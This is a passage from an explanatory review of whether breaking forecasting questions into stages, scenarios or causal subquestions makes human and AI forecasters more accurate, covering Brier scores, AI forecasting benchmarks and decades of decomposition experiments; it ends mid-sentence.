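# Does breaking questions into causal subquestions make AI forecasters more accurate?

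## What a decomposed forecast is and how its accuracy is measured

Judgmental forecasting means putting probabilities on future events that no standard statistical model covers, such as a government falling or a regulator approving a drug. Intelligence analysts, prediction market traders and hobbyists in public tournaments all do it, and in recent years language models have started doing it too. A forecaster can give one probability for the whole question, which is a *direct forecast*, or break the question into subquestions, answer those and combine the answers, which is *decomposition*. Decomposition is common advice, but whether it makes forecasts more accurate depends on how the forecaster picks the subquestions, answers them and combines the answers.

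### Three routes to 36%

Here is an invented question: will the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approve a certain new drug by the end of next year? (Real forecasters get questions much like it. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, had AI agents write 1,499 questions about late 2025, and one of them asked whether the FDA would approve an eye treatment called reproxalap by 31 December.)

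The direct route is short. The forecaster reads about the drug, the company and the agency, thinks it over, and says 36%.

The second route is a chain of stages. The FDA has to accept the application for review (probability 0.9). If it does, it has to reach a decision before the deadline (0.8). If it decides in time, it has to approve the application (0.5). Multiplying the three probabilities gives 0.36.

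The 0.8 and the 0.5 are *conditional probabilities*: each is the probability of one event on the assumption that others have happened. Formally, the probability of B given A is

P(B | A) = P(A and B) / P(A),

and rearranging that, then repeating it for a third event, gives the *chain rule*:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B).

The 0.5 is the probability of approval given that the application has already got through and the decision has come on time. The probability of a timely approval as seen from today is 0.36. Forecasters can easily lose track of these conditions, and using 0.36 in place of 0.5 would count the earlier steps twice and give 0.26.

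The third route splits the question by scenario. Suppose a last clinical trial will report before the FDA decides. The forecaster gives it a 0.4 chance of success, and thinks a timely approval has probability 0.6 if it succeeds and 0.2 if it fails (earlier trials looked good, so failure isn't fatal). Then:

0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.24 + 0.12 = 0.36.

This is the *law of total probability*, which multiplies the answer in each scenario by the probability of that scenario and adds the results. It works for any set of scenarios, as long as exactly one of them must come true.

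The example's figures were chosen so that the three numbers agree, as they should when they describe the same outcomes. Suppose there are 100 equally likely ways the next year could go. The FDA accepts the application in 90 of them, decides on time in 72 of those 90, and approves the drug in 36 of those 72. Sorting the same 100 by trial result gives 40 successes, 24 of which end in timely approval, and 60 failures, 12 of which do. The total is again 36 because both methods count the same cases.

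If a forecaster's beliefs are *coherent*, meaning that they obey the rules of probability, every valid way of breaking down a question gives the same probability as a direct forecast. Decomposition by itself adds no information, because it only rearranges what the forecaster already believes. If a decomposed forecast is more accurate than a direct one, something else must have changed.

### Parts, causes and indicators

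Subquestions come in different kinds, and people often run them together.

Some subquestions are logical parts of the outcome. For example, a drug is approved by December if the FDA approves it in either the first or the second half of the year, so a forecaster can estimate the probability of each and add them. Neither part is a reason for the FDA to approve the drug.

Other subquestions are *causal subquestions*, which are about events that would help to cause or prevent the outcome. For example, a successful trial would help to bring about approval, and a safety scare would help to prevent it. A cause can also be a logical requirement. The FDA can't approve an application that it refused to review, so accepting the application for review is both a cause of approval and a necessary step towards it. A successful trial isn't a requirement, since a third of the approvals in the numbers above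 (12 of 36) come after a failed trial.

Other events are only indicators of the outcome. If the company starts hiring sales staff for the drug, that's decent evidence that approval is coming, because the company presumably knows something about the drug's chances. But the hiring doesn't influence the FDA, so hiring the same people as a bluff wouldn't change those chances.

The law of total probability holds whether the subquestion is about an indicator, such as "the company hires sales staff", or a cause, such as "the trial succeeds". The difference matters when the forecaster has to estimate the conditional probabilities, or when somebody wants to use the forecast to decide what to do. An indicator can be the most useful subquestion for predicting an outcome even if changing the indicator would not change the outcome.

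### Scoring a forecast

The usual measure of accuracy for probability forecasts is the *Brier score*, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. It is the average, over all questions, of the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. On the drug question, a forecast of 0.36 scores (0.36 − 1)² = 0.41 if the FDA approves the drug in time and 0.36² = 0.13 if it doesn't. A forecaster who answers 0.5 to every question always scores 0.25.

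Counting how often forecasters are right can't always distinguish an accurate probability from an overconfident one. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an event with a true probability of 0.6, for which Alice forecasts 0.6 and Bob forecasts 1. Both favor Yes, so both are right 60% of the time, but Alice's expected Brier score is 0.24 and Bob's is 0.40 (lower is better). The Brier score is a *proper* scoring rule, meaning that forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they actually believe.

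It takes many questions to detect a small difference in accuracy. Suppose that events of a certain kind happen 70% of the time, and compare a forecaster who always says 0.7 with one who always says 0.6. The first forecaster's Brier score is better by 0.01 per question on average, but the standard deviation of the gap on a single question is about nine times that. It would take about 340 independent questions for the expected gap to reach two standard errors. If a new method improves the Brier score by 0.01 on a hundred questions, the improvement may therefore be due to luck.

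A single Brier score also mixes together several things, and researchers often take it apart. They sort the forecasts into bins (0–10%, 10–20% and so on) and use this identity, which is exact when all forecasts in a bin are equal and close otherwise:

Brier score = calibration − refinement + uncertainty.

The *calibration* term is the average squared gap between the forecaster's probability in each bin and how often the events in that bin happened, so zero is perfect. The *refinement* term is the average squared gap between how often events happened in each bin and how often they happened overall. Higher refinement is better, because the term is large when the high bins contain mostly events that happened and the low bins mostly events that didn't. The *uncertainty* term is *s*(1 − *s*), where *s* is the share of all the events that happened, so it is the same for everyone who answers the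 same questions.

Back to drugs. Imagine 100 applications like the one above, of which 40 had successful trials (24 approved in time) and 60 had failed ones (12 approved in time), and three forecasters:

| Forecaster | Calibration | Refinement | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Says 0.36 every time | 0 | 0 | 0.230 | 0.230 |
| Knows the trial result; says 0.6 after success, 0.2 after failure | 0 | 0.038 | 0.230 | 0.192 |
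| Knows the trial result; says 0.8 after success, 0.1 after failure | 0.022 | 0.038 | 0.230 | 0.214 |

The overconfident forecaster in the third row gets a better Brier score than the one in the first row, who is perfectly calibrated but can't tell one drug from another. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) warns that a forecaster who separates Yes from No events well can get a good Brier score while being overconfident, but anyone who has to weigh a probability against costs needs that probability to be accurate. An investor who relied on the overconfident forecaster's 0.8 would lose money, since only 60% of the drugs given that probability succeed.

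Real results show the same split between calibration and refinement. On Bosse and colleagues' questions, OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini had a slightly lower calibration error than the larger GPT-5 (0.015 against 0.018), but its overall score was worse (0.155 against 0.149) because its refinement was lower (0.067 against 0.076).

### What an AI forecaster is, and how good it is

An AI forecaster is a language model plus software that, at minimum, searches for news, gives the model the results along with the question, and extracts a probability. Metaculus, a forecasting platform that runs tournaments for such bots, built very plain ones of its own for its 2025 contests. Each ran one internet search, generated five forecasts from one simple prompt, and aggregated them into a final answer. In spring 2026, Metaculus prompted the model to write down how much time was left, what would happen if nothing changed,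 one scenario that ended in No and one that ended in Yes, and then a single probability. This is still a direct forecast, because the model considers scenarios but doesn't assign probabilities to them.

More complex systems add more searching, more models and more averaging, and some also write subquestions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, from July 2026, describes a system built by the company Cassi AI that was then leading the institute's benchmark. The system generates subquestions and search queries, retrieves current material, filters it for relevance and recency, and collects forecasts from an ensemble of models. Another model then examines their reasoning and produces the final number. Because Cassi's rank reflects all these steps together, we can't tell from it how much the subquestions contribute.

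As of late 2026, the best AI forecasters are roughly level with very good human forecasters, at least on questions that resolve within months. The cleanest comparison is probably the Metaculus series, in which ten professionals and the ten best bots compete as teams on the same questions. The professionals led by 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025. By summer 2026 their lead was 0.26 points, which is not statistically significant, though four of the ten professionals still outscored every bot (Wilson 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). On ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute found several AI systems statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters (people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments). Good Judgment, which sells superforecasts, objects in *Not So Fast* that the human scores come from one round in July 2024, in which people worked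 largely alone. The institute also lists the age of the human data among its caveats. In the Metaculus Cup, where people and bots compete together, bots held five of the top ten places in August 2026, including first, according to *Tetlock Among the Machines* by de Neufville (2026), who was working with one of the competing AI companies. Market prices are harder to beat. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, compared 527 ForecastBench entries with market prices and found 442 significantly worse and none demonstrably better, after allowing for the number of tests. Yang and colleagues found GPT-5 about even with the market in 2025 (0.184 against 0.187, mostly on sports), but markets pulled ahead of the models in the last hours before an event resolved.

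### Where an improvement could come from

If rearranging coherent beliefs changes nothing, how could decomposition ever help a forecaster, human or AI?

One way is through better research. In the table, a forecaster who splits the question by trial result without knowing the result still ends up at 0.36 for every drug and scores 0.230, while one who finds out the result scores 0.192. The split may well have suggested what to look up, but the improvement came from learning the result. Research tends to make AI forecasters more accurate, though not always. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) follows two versions of an AI agent as they gather material on 229 ForecastBench questions. The first version's Brier score improved from 0.200 to 0.160 between its first recorded forecast and its last, with little change over the final quarter. The second version,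 trained by a different method, worsened slightly from 0.176 to 0.183, while its average confidence rose from 70% to 75%.

A forecaster that uses subquestions usually also does more searching, so a better score may be due to the searching rather than the subquestions. A fair test would give the direct forecaster the same material.

Decomposition may also help because the pieces can be easier to judge than the whole. Bosse and colleagues distinguish *research difficulty* (getting better information) from *judgment difficulty* (making better predictions from the same information), and point out that one can partly substitute for the other. For example, a forecaster who looks up how often earthquakes happen needs less intuition. Similarly, a forecaster asked "will the FDA accept this drug application for review?" can check how often it accepted past applications. "Will this drug be approved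 by December?" has no such record, or at least not directly. But some pieces can be harder to judge than the whole. The scenario split requires estimating the chance of approval after a *failed* trial, which is a strange thing to estimate and has fewer precedents.

This second kind of gain exists only because real forecasters are not coherent. The standard example of incoherence, which Yang and colleagues take from earlier work, is a model that gives the Democrats and the Republicans each a 60% chance of winning the same election. Yang and colleagues found that most current models handle simple cases of mutually exclusive or nested outcomes correctly. But a model could pass such checks and still give 50% when asked about the drug directly and 36% when asked in stages. At least one of those numbers is wrong, and the mismatch doesn't show which. There is no general reason to trust the longer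 calculation more.

The last possibility is that errors cancel. If the forecaster puts the first stage at 0.95 instead of 0.9 and the second at 0.75 instead of 0.8, the product still rounds to 0.36. Averaging whole forecasts also lets errors cancel, which is why so many bots ask their model the same question several times. Errors can also cancel across models. Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, sorted 70 AI forecasters into 16 overlapping comparisons and tested whether combining two weaker ones, with weights learned from past questions, could match the strongest. In 11 of the 16, at least one such pair matched or beat it. Adding more models did not reliably help, and in the Metaculus contest that Wilson describes, a team of all 274 bots did far worse against the professionals than the top ten did.

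Errors cancel only if some estimates are too high and others too low. A forecaster who sets every stage of the drug question ten points too low gets 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.22 instead of 0.36, and averaging repeated runs with the same bias won't correct the error.

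## When breaking up a quantity helps people estimate it

Most of the evidence for decomposing questions comes from experiments in which people estimated quantities, such as the number of car accidents in a year, rather than probabilities. The advice predates this evidence. Armstrong (1986), in *Research on Forecasting*, listed what a well-read forecaster would have believed in 1960, and the first item was to decompose "whenever feasible". After reviewing the next 25 years of research, Armstrong judged the advice reasonable but found little evidence for it and little to show when decomposition works best.

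### The early experiments

Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon (1975) ran one of the few direct tests. In *The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments*, they asked 151 Wharton School students to estimate up to five quantities each, ranging from the number of families in the United States to the number of postcards that Philadelphia high schools sent in for a radio contest. Half the students answered directly. The other half answered subquestions, and the researchers combined the answers. For example, to estimate how many packs of Polaroid color film Americans used in 1970, the second group estimated the US population, the size of the average family, the percentage of families with a camera, the percentage of those families with a Polaroid, the number of packs each Polaroid owner used, and the share of that film that was color.

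To compare errors on such different quantities, the researchers divided the larger of the estimate and the true value by the smaller. Later papers call the result the *error ratio*. If the true value is 10, answers of 2 and 50 both have an error ratio of 5. A perfect answer has a ratio of 1.

Three groups of students received slightly different instructions, which gave 13 comparisons between direct and decomposed answers. The decomposed answers had the lower median error in 11, tied in one and did slightly worse in one. Decomposition helped most on the questions that people found hardest. When students estimated how many pounds of tobacco were grown in a year, 64% of the direct answers were wrong by a factor of ten or more, compared with 20% of the decomposed ones. Decomposition made almost no difference on the number of families, which students could already estimate to within about 40%.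 Every group's answers to the postcard question were too far off to be useful, even with subquestions, which cut the median error ratio in one group from 831 to 148.

The researchers wrote the subquestions themselves and chose parts that people would know something about. In a side test, 11 students who broke up two problems on their own did worse than 11 who got ready-made subquestions, though the difference was not statistically significant. *Creating Algorithms as an Aid to Judgment* (Lichtenstein, MacGregor and Slovic, 1989) later found that people can learn to write usable breakdowns, but that one wrong fact can seriously bias the result.

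In 1988, MacGregor, Lichtenstein and Slovic published a larger version of the 1975 experiment, with 16 quantities such as the value of cars the United States imported in a year. Decomposition improved accuracy again, and by then it seemed widely useful and low-risk.

### Three conditions, and a second look at the old data

MacGregor and Armstrong (1994) argued in *Judgmental Decomposition* that breaking up a quantity helps only under certain conditions. The target should be hard to estimate, and people should be able to estimate the parts with smaller relative errors than the target. The errors in the parts also should not have a strong positive correlation, because errors in the same direction compound when the parts are multiplied. Two factors that are each 20% too high give a product that is 44% too high (1.2 × 1.2 = 1.44), whereas a factor that is too high can offset one that is too low.

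From this they predicted that decomposition would help most with quantities that are both extreme and uncertain. People have little feel for very large numbers, and may replace one with a number that seems more reasonable. Their own 1975 article misprinted the number of postcards as 66.5 billion instead of 66.5 million, and other researchers cited it without objecting. The quantity must also be uncertain, because someone who already knows a large number, such as the distance to the sun, doesn't need to break it up.

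They first sorted the quantities from the older experiments. Six from the 1988 study, including amounts of mail, gasoline and cigarettes, had more than seven digits and drew widely differing estimates. For these, the median error ratio was 99.3 with direct estimates and 3.0 with decomposition. For five ordinary quantities, such as the number of physicians, direct estimates did slightly better (1.8 versus 2.3). The pattern was less clear in the 1975 data. Decomposition cut the error from 18.0 to 5.7 on three extreme quantities, but it also cut it from 5.4 to 2.3 on the one ordinary quantity.

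The 1988 figures are errors of each group's pooled estimate, not of a typical person. MacGregor and Armstrong pooled the answers with a *geometric mean*, an average of logarithms, in which a guess ten times too high cancels one ten times too low. A pooled error of 99.3 therefore means people were mostly wrong in the same direction, and asking more of them would not have helped. Decomposition removed most of that shared error. The contrast between extreme and ordinary quantities may be somewhat exaggerated, though, because the authors chose the cutoff after the data were collected and left out the five quantities in the middle.

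### The 1994 experiment

MacGregor and Armstrong ran a new test with 280 people recruited through a University of Oregon newspaper. They randomly assigned people to the direct or the decomposed version and collected 1,078 estimates of ten quantities. The error ratios below are geometric means across individuals.

| Quantity (US unless stated) | True value | Direct | Decomposed | Significant difference? |
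|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circumference of a 50-cent coin, inches | 3.71 | 1.82 | 1.41 | Yes |
| Presidents | 41 | 1.23 | 1.35 | No |
| Argentine immigrants per year | 2,800 | 4.89 | 46.77 | Yes |
| Bank failures in one year | 4,004 | 10.45 | 19.50 | No |
| Area in square miles | 3,540,940 | 33.88 | 1.70 | Yes |
| Circulation of *TV Guide* | 16,900,000 | 7.76 | 10.96 | No |
| Pairs of athletic shoes made per year | 23,400,000 | 19.95 | 15.85 | No |
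| Auto accidents per year | 24,100,000 | 93.33 | 1.86 | Yes |
| Pairs of men's pants made per year | 124,000,000 | 17.38 | 10.00 | No |
| Bushels of wheat per year, worldwide | 4,243,000,000 | 45.71 | 6.92 | Yes |

Decomposition improved estimates of auto accidents the most. The middle half of the direct guesses ran from 100,000 to about 1.5 million, so at least three quarters of people guessed too low by a factor of about 16 or more. But the reported average error ratio of 1.86 for the decomposed estimates looks too low. By the same paper's quartiles, a quarter of those estimates were 1.2 million or lower and another quarter were 63 million or higher, and with that spread the average error ratio cannot be below about 2.7. Perhaps 1.86 is the error of the pooled estimate, but the improvement is large either way.

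But decomposition hurt estimates of how many Argentines immigrated to the US. The middle half of the direct guesses ran from 2,000 to 20,000, a range that includes the correct answer of 2,800, while the decomposed estimates ran from 4,000 to 550,000. People disagreed about each part as much as they did about the target, so the parts were no easier to estimate, and MacGregor and Armstrong add that the errors were not independent. The breakdown also introduced extreme numbers into a question with a moderate answer. People had to estimate the US population, which the median person got wrong by a factor of nearly two. Getting from some 260 million people to 2,800 immigrants then takes a fraction of about one in 90,000, and few people have any feel for a fraction that small.

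The reported "20-fold improvement" for the six extreme quantities comes from subtracting one error ratio from the other. Dividing them gives a typical improvement of three or four times, and estimates improved significantly for only three of the six quantities. The evidence that decomposition harms easy estimates is even weaker and comes largely from one quantity, the number of Argentine immigrants, for which estimates got significantly worse. Of the other three ordinary quantities, one had significantly better estimates, and the changes in the other two could be due to chance.

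There was more support for the condition that the parts be easier to estimate than the target. MacGregor and Armstrong checked this for six of the ten quantities, and the parts were easier for the coin, the presidents and the wheat. Of these three, only wheat was a hard target, and its estimates improved by far the most. For the other three (*TV Guide*, immigrants and bank failures), the parts were not easier, and decomposition made the estimates worse, significantly so in one case.

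People also stated how likely their estimate was to be within 10% of the truth. Those who estimated directly expected to be that close 38.9% of the time, but were only 10.9% of the time. Those who used decomposition expected 32.6% and achieved 9.0%. Decomposition made people slightly less overconfident and removed enormous errors, but it didn't bring more estimates within 10% of the truth. In *Decomposed Versus Holistic Estimates of Effort Required for Software Writing Tasks*, programming students gave probability ranges for how long their own projects would take. Almost half the actual times fell in the extreme 1% tails of those ranges, and estimating each subtask separately didn't reduce this overconfidence at all.

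Later summaries have been more favorable to decomposition. *Golden Rule of Forecasting* (Armstrong, Green and Graefe, 2014) cites three experiments by MacGregor, covering 31 highly uncertain quantities in total, in which decomposition cut median error ratios by 36%, 50% and 67%. It also reports finding no study in which following any of its guidelines, which include decomposition, made forecasts less accurate. That is hard to reconcile with Armstrong's own result on Argentine immigrants, unless the guideline covers only cases where decomposition is likely to help.

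### Language models estimating quantities

Language models make the same errors with extreme numbers. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, gave 529 estimation problems to 15 small and mid-sized open models. Every model underestimated large quantities and overestimated small ones, with the crossover typically around two million. As with the people in the 1988 study, pooling helped little, and averaging thirty answers from the same model reduced its error by a median of 1.7%.

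The results were discouraging, even though this looks like a situation in which decomposition should help. When the models listed factors and a program multiplied them, the share of answers wrong by more than a factor of 100 rose from 51.5% to 66.9%. Fortuna and Bertalanič blame the choice of factors, since having a program do the arithmetic cannot correct for wrong numbers. In a less demanding version, each model followed one of five templates for breaking up the problem. This reduced the error by about 5%, but the gain was not significant after correcting for the number of tests. The models had their reasoning modes switched off and none was a frontier model, so the best current AI forecasters might choose much better factors. Still, the experiment shows that multiplying the factors a model lists can give a worse estimate than its first guess.

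### Forecasts of time series

Some of the better results come from *time series*, measurements of the same thing over time, such as monthly sales. Edmundson (1990), in *Decomposition; a strategy for judgemental forecasting*, had people extend a series using a graphical tool. They drew the trend, then the seasonal pattern, then judged what remained, and the tool removed each component from view once they had finished with it. Their combined forecasts were significantly more accurate than unaided judgment, and also beat a standard statistical method.

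In *Forecasting support systems for the incorporation of event information*, Webby, O'Connor and Edmundson (2005) studied time series that several special events had disturbed at once. People made better forecasts with an aid that made them estimate each event's effect separately. Contrary to the researchers' expectation, the aid did not help most when there was the most information to handle.

The closest match to causal subquestions is *Decomposition by Causal Forces*, in which Armstrong, Collopy and Yokum split time series into parts driven by different causes. For example, the number of road deaths depends on how much people drive, which might be rising, and on deaths per mile, which might be falling. The method cut the typical error by more than half on nine series that fully or partly met their conditions for using it, and had little effect on three that didn't.

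In all these studies the parts were things that people could see in a chart or had some reason to know about. Goodwin and Wright (1993) warned in *Improving judgmental time series forecasting* that decomposition can reduce accuracy if the separate judgments are more complex or less familiar than the original one, or if there are so many that people get tired. Lawrence, Goodwin and colleagues (2006) repeated the warning in *Judgmental forecasting* and found that only a few studies had compared decomposition with a control group. They wrote that many proposals for decomposition rested on an "act of faith".

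### What carries over to probabilities

niplav (2024), a blogger who went through this literature looking for support for multiplying probabilities, pointed out that splitting up a time series is a very different task. The experiments on quantities are closer, but they also differ in an important way. Decomposition did best where direct guesses were wrong by a factor of 20 or 100, and most probabilities leave no room for that. If the right answer is 0.36, even a forecast of 1 is less than three times too high, and a forecaster would have to answer 0.0036 to be a hundred times too low. In this respect an ordinary forecasting question is more like the number of presidents than the number of auto accidents. There is less error for decomposition to remove, and it can still add some.

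One question from the 1975 experiment is almost a chain of probabilities. To estimate how many students dropped out of high school in a year, people estimated the US population, the percentage of the population in school, the percentage of those students in high school, and the percentage of high school students who dropped out. The percentages multiply together like the stages of the drug question, and their true product is a little over 1%. Decomposition cut the median error ratio from above 5 to just above 2 in two groups of students and made no difference in the third. This is some evidence for multiplying stages when the final probability is small, although the students were estimating facts about the recent past, not the future.

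The older findings ought to apply best to rare events. MacGregor and Armstrong give the chance that an American will die of botulism in the next year, about one in 100 million, as an example of an extremely small value. Most people can't tell one in ten thousand from one in a million by intuition, but they may be able to estimate that each of three stages leading to an event has a chance of about one in twenty, which multiply to one in 8,000. The benefit would barely show in the Brier score. A forecaster who says 1% when the right answer is 0.01% scores only about 0.0001 points worse on average, but an insurer who relied on that forecast would overestimate the risk by a factor of a hundred.

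Access to information also matters. The people in these experiments couldn't look anything up, whereas an AI forecaster with web search can find the number of auto accidents. For future events, as for the drug question, records often exist for only some of the parts. Experiments on probabilities themselves are needed to test whether people forecast such events better by breaking them into parts.

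### A test to apply before decomposing

MacGregor and Armstrong ended with a procedure for quantities: check that people feel unsure about the target, ask about 20 of them for estimates to see whether it is likely to have seven or more digits, and decompose only if the estimates then agree more closely than direct ones. Counting digits makes no sense for most probabilities, but the rest adapts fairly easily:

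1. **Is the whole question hard to answer directly?** The forecaster writes down a direct forecast and a plausible range before doing anything else. If a good record of similar cases already supports a narrow range, there is little to gain from going further.
2. **Are the parts easier?** Each subquestion gets a range as well. In the drug question, acceptance for review passes this test, and approval after a failed trial probably doesn't.
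3. **Could one mistake push several answers the same way?** Someone who thinks the FDA is more lenient than it is will overestimate both acceptance and approval, and the product will be worse than either.
4. **Does another breakdown give a similar answer?** MacGregor's handbook chapter, *Decomposition for Judgmental Forecasting and Estimation*, recommends trying several and combining the results. If two breakdowns are far apart, at least one contains a bad estimate, and it is worth looking for it before averaging them.

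## What human probability experiments and forecasting tournaments show

Decomposition has a weaker record with probabilities than with extreme quantities. It has made people's answers to quiz questions more consistent and more accurate, but it produced no gain in a direct test on forecasts of real events. Some ways of breaking up a question make probability estimates worse.

### When splitting by scenario reduces random error

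People who answer the same hard question twice often give two different probabilities, so part of any single answer is random error. Ravinder, Kleinmuntz and Dyer (1988), in *The Reliability of Subjective Probabilities Obtained Through Decomposition*, derived a formula for how much random error remains after someone answers the parts of a question and combines the answers.

A simplified version of the calculation works for the drug question, split by the result of the last trial. Call the probability of a successful trial *q*, the probability of approval after a success *a*, and the probability of approval after a failure *b*. The combined forecast is *qa* + (1 − *q*)*b*. If the forecaster's errors in *q*, *a* and *b* are small and independent, and each has a standard deviation of σ, then the combined forecast has a standard deviation of about

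σ × √(*q*² + (1 − *q*)² + (*a* − *b*)²).

With the earlier figures (*q* = 0.4, *a* = 0.6, *b* = 0.2), the square root is 0.82. If a direct forecast also has a standard deviation of σ, splitting the question removes about 18% of the random error. The first two terms add up to less than one because each scenario counts for only part of the answer, and the errors in *a* and *b* partly cancel. The last term is the error added by estimating *q*.

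That added error can wipe out the gain. If the trial nearly determines the drug's outcome, so that *a* is 0.95 and *b* is 0.05, the square root is 1.15 and the split forecast is noisier than the direct one. Unless the forecaster can estimate the trial's chances better than the drug's, asking about the trial amounts to asking the original question again.

Under the same assumptions, multiplying the three stages in the drug question gives an estimate with a standard deviation of 0.94σ, which reduces the random error by only about 6%.

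There is no general rule that splitting a question into more scenarios improves the forecast. With five equally likely scenarios, errors in the conditional probabilities would cancel further, but the forecaster would also have to estimate the probabilities of five scenarios and imagine narrower and stranger situations. *Choosing the number of conditioning events in judgemental forecasting* (1997) criticizes earlier analyses for assuming that people judge each scenario equally well however many there are. The paper models how precision might change as the number grows, and finds cases in which splitting never helps, cases in which it always helps, and cases in which it helps only near some best number of scenarios.

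Kleinmuntz, Fennema and Peecher (1996), in *Conditioned assessment of subjective probabilities*, tested the method in two experiments with graduate business students. They compared direct answers to 32 general knowledge questions with answers that split each question on a related event. Students filled in the questionnaire more than once, which let the researchers measure consistency. The split answers were more consistent and more accurate.

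Kleinmuntz and colleagues attribute the improvement to random errors cancelling out and to the combined probabilities being less extreme. A weighted average of two probabilities always lies between them, so it pulls forecasts away from 0 and 1, which helps people who are overconfident. A forecaster might get some of this benefit with less effort by moving every direct answer a little towards 50%. Multiplying the probabilities of successive stages doesn't have the same benefit, because a product is never higher than its lowest factor, and a long chain can push the forecast close to zero.

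### Multiplying forecasts of real events

Wright, Saunders and Ayton (1988), in *The consistency, coherence and calibration of holistic, decomposed and recomposed judgemental probability forecasts*, tested forecasts of real events rather than quiz questions, whose answers somebody already knows. The 36 students in the study gave probabilities for events such as the pound falling below one dollar in the next two months. They also forecast compound events, such as two things both happening, and gave the simple and conditional probabilities from which the researchers could calculate the same compound forecasts using the rules of probability.

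The calculated forecasts were no better calibrated than the direct ones and no better at separating events that happened from events that didn't. The students did about as well on compound events as on simple ones when they judged both directly, which the researchers had not expected. If compound events aren't harder to judge, there is little reason to break them up. The study found no sign of a large gain from calculating the forecasts, though with only 36 students it could have missed a modest one.

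Twenty years later, *Expert Judgement of Probability and Risk* (Wright, Bolger and Rowe, 2009) still found little evidence on whether calculated probabilities are better calibrated. It illustrates the case for decomposition with the chance of drawing two aces in a row from a pack of cards. Most people can see that the chances are 4/52 for the first draw and 3/51 for the second, but few can multiply these in their heads to get 0.0045. A calculator would fix people's errors if they came mostly from arithmetic like this.

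Letting a calculator combine the parts makes probabilities more coherent. But in the 1988 study, and in another that Wright and others published in 1994, people with more coherent probabilities were not better calibrated. The review by Wright, Bolger and Rowe suggests that the parts may be biased and that combining them then magnifies the bias. Another possibility is that the researchers broke up the questions in ways that didn't match how people thought about them, so the parts were no easier than the whole. The reviewers therefore recommend letting people choose their own breakdown. But the small side test from 1975 gave weak evidence that ready-made subquestions work better.

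Fisk, Marshall and colleagues (2019), in *An account of subjective probability judgment for joint events*, argue that most people directly judge how likely two events are to happen together by starting from the probability of the less likely one and adjusting it up or down more or less at random, with the other event playing no obvious role. The paper's example is a boy whose two friends come to play football 20% and 85% of the time. If the friends decide independently, both will come 17% of the time, so 20% is a reasonable starting point. But adjusting upwards produces the *conjunction fallacy*, which is rating two events together as more likely than one of them alone.

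The shortcut should produce large errors on long chains of likely stages. If people treat ten stages the way Fisk and colleagues think they treat two, their direct forecast for ten stages with a probability of 0.9 each would be near 0.9, whereas the product is 0.35. Multiplication might therefore help more with long chains than it did in the 1988 experiment, unless people also underestimate the probability of each stage, as critics who warn of a *multiple-stage fallacy* believe.

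### Are causes easier to judge than indicators?

Causal subquestions have an intuitive appeal. It seems easier to say how likely a disease is to cause a fever than how likely a person with a fever is to have the disease. Burns and Pearl (1980), in *On the Value of Synthetic Judgments*, tested this intuition. (Judea Pearl later became famous for work on the mathematics of causation.)

To get percentages for other people to estimate, the researchers first asked 107 engineering undergraduates 24 yes-or-no questions about themselves. The questions formed 12 pairs, each covering a likely cause and its effect, such as having a mother with blue eyes and having blue eyes, or taking typing in high school and being able to type at least 40 words a minute. Then 58 graduate students, paid according to their accuracy, guessed the percentages.

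For each pair, half the graduate students worked from cause to effect. For example, they estimated how many undergraduates had blue-eyed mothers, how many of those had blue eyes themselves, and how many of the rest did. The other half worked from effect to cause, estimating how many undergraduates had blue eyes, how many of those had blue-eyed mothers, and how many of the rest did.

Either set of three numbers is enough to calculate the other. Suppose someone guesses that 30% of the mothers have blue eyes, along with 60% of those mothers' children and 10% of the other children. The law of total probability gives the share of undergraduates with blue eyes:

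0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.25.

Bayes' theorem then gives the share of blue-eyed undergraduates who have blue-eyed mothers:

(0.3 × 0.6) / 0.25 = 0.72.

Burns and Pearl could therefore compare the calculated 72% with the direct guesses of people who had worked backwards, and check both against the truth.

The two methods did about equally well. Only nine of several dozen comparisons showed a significant difference. Estimates from causal judgments were better in six of those nine, and calculated estimates beat direct ones in five, about what chance would produce. Burns and Pearl were surprised, since they had believed that causal reasoning was more natural, and they concluded that breaking a problem into parts does not always help.

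They also describe an earlier experiment by Gettys and colleagues, in which people drew conclusions from several stages of uncertain evidence. On a problem about students' heights, scores, gender and majors, direct judgments were almost as accurate as calculated ones. Calculation was clearly better only in a second experiment, which used a version of the textbook problem about drawing from urns. Perhaps people can do without the calculation when they know the subject from everyday life.

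Forecasters rarely have that much experience with what they are forecasting, and a causal subquestion may still be the best way for them to decide what to look up. But the experiment gives little evidence that people judge a probability more accurately just because it is the probability of an effect given its cause.

### Listing possibilities raises their probability

Besides splitting a question into stages, scenarios or causes, people often list the different ways an event could happen, estimate the probability of each and add the estimates. This method creates its own bias.

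Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, gave 59 hospital doctors the case of a 22-year-old woman with pain in the lower right of the abdomen. Half the doctors estimated the probability of gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The others had a longer list that added appendicitis and two other conditions. "None of the above" on the short list covers the same illnesses as the three extra conditions plus "none of the above" on the long one. Doctors gave it an average of 50%, but the matching items on the long list added up to 69%. Doctors with the short list put the probability of gastroenteritis at 31%, compared with 16% for those with the long list.

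Spelling out what a category contains raises its judged probability, which is known as the *unpacking effect*. In *Support Theory*, Tversky and Koehler (1994) explain the effect by proposing that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, not to the events themselves. A more detailed description can remind people of possibilities they had forgotten and make those they had already considered more vivid.

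If forgetting is the problem, unpacking may well improve the forecast. A doctor who hadn't thought of appendicitis ought to raise the probability of "something else" on seeing it listed. But Redelmeier and colleagues also found the effect where there was nothing to forget. They described a 67-year-old man with a heart attack to 52 expert physicians and asked each of them about one of four outcomes:

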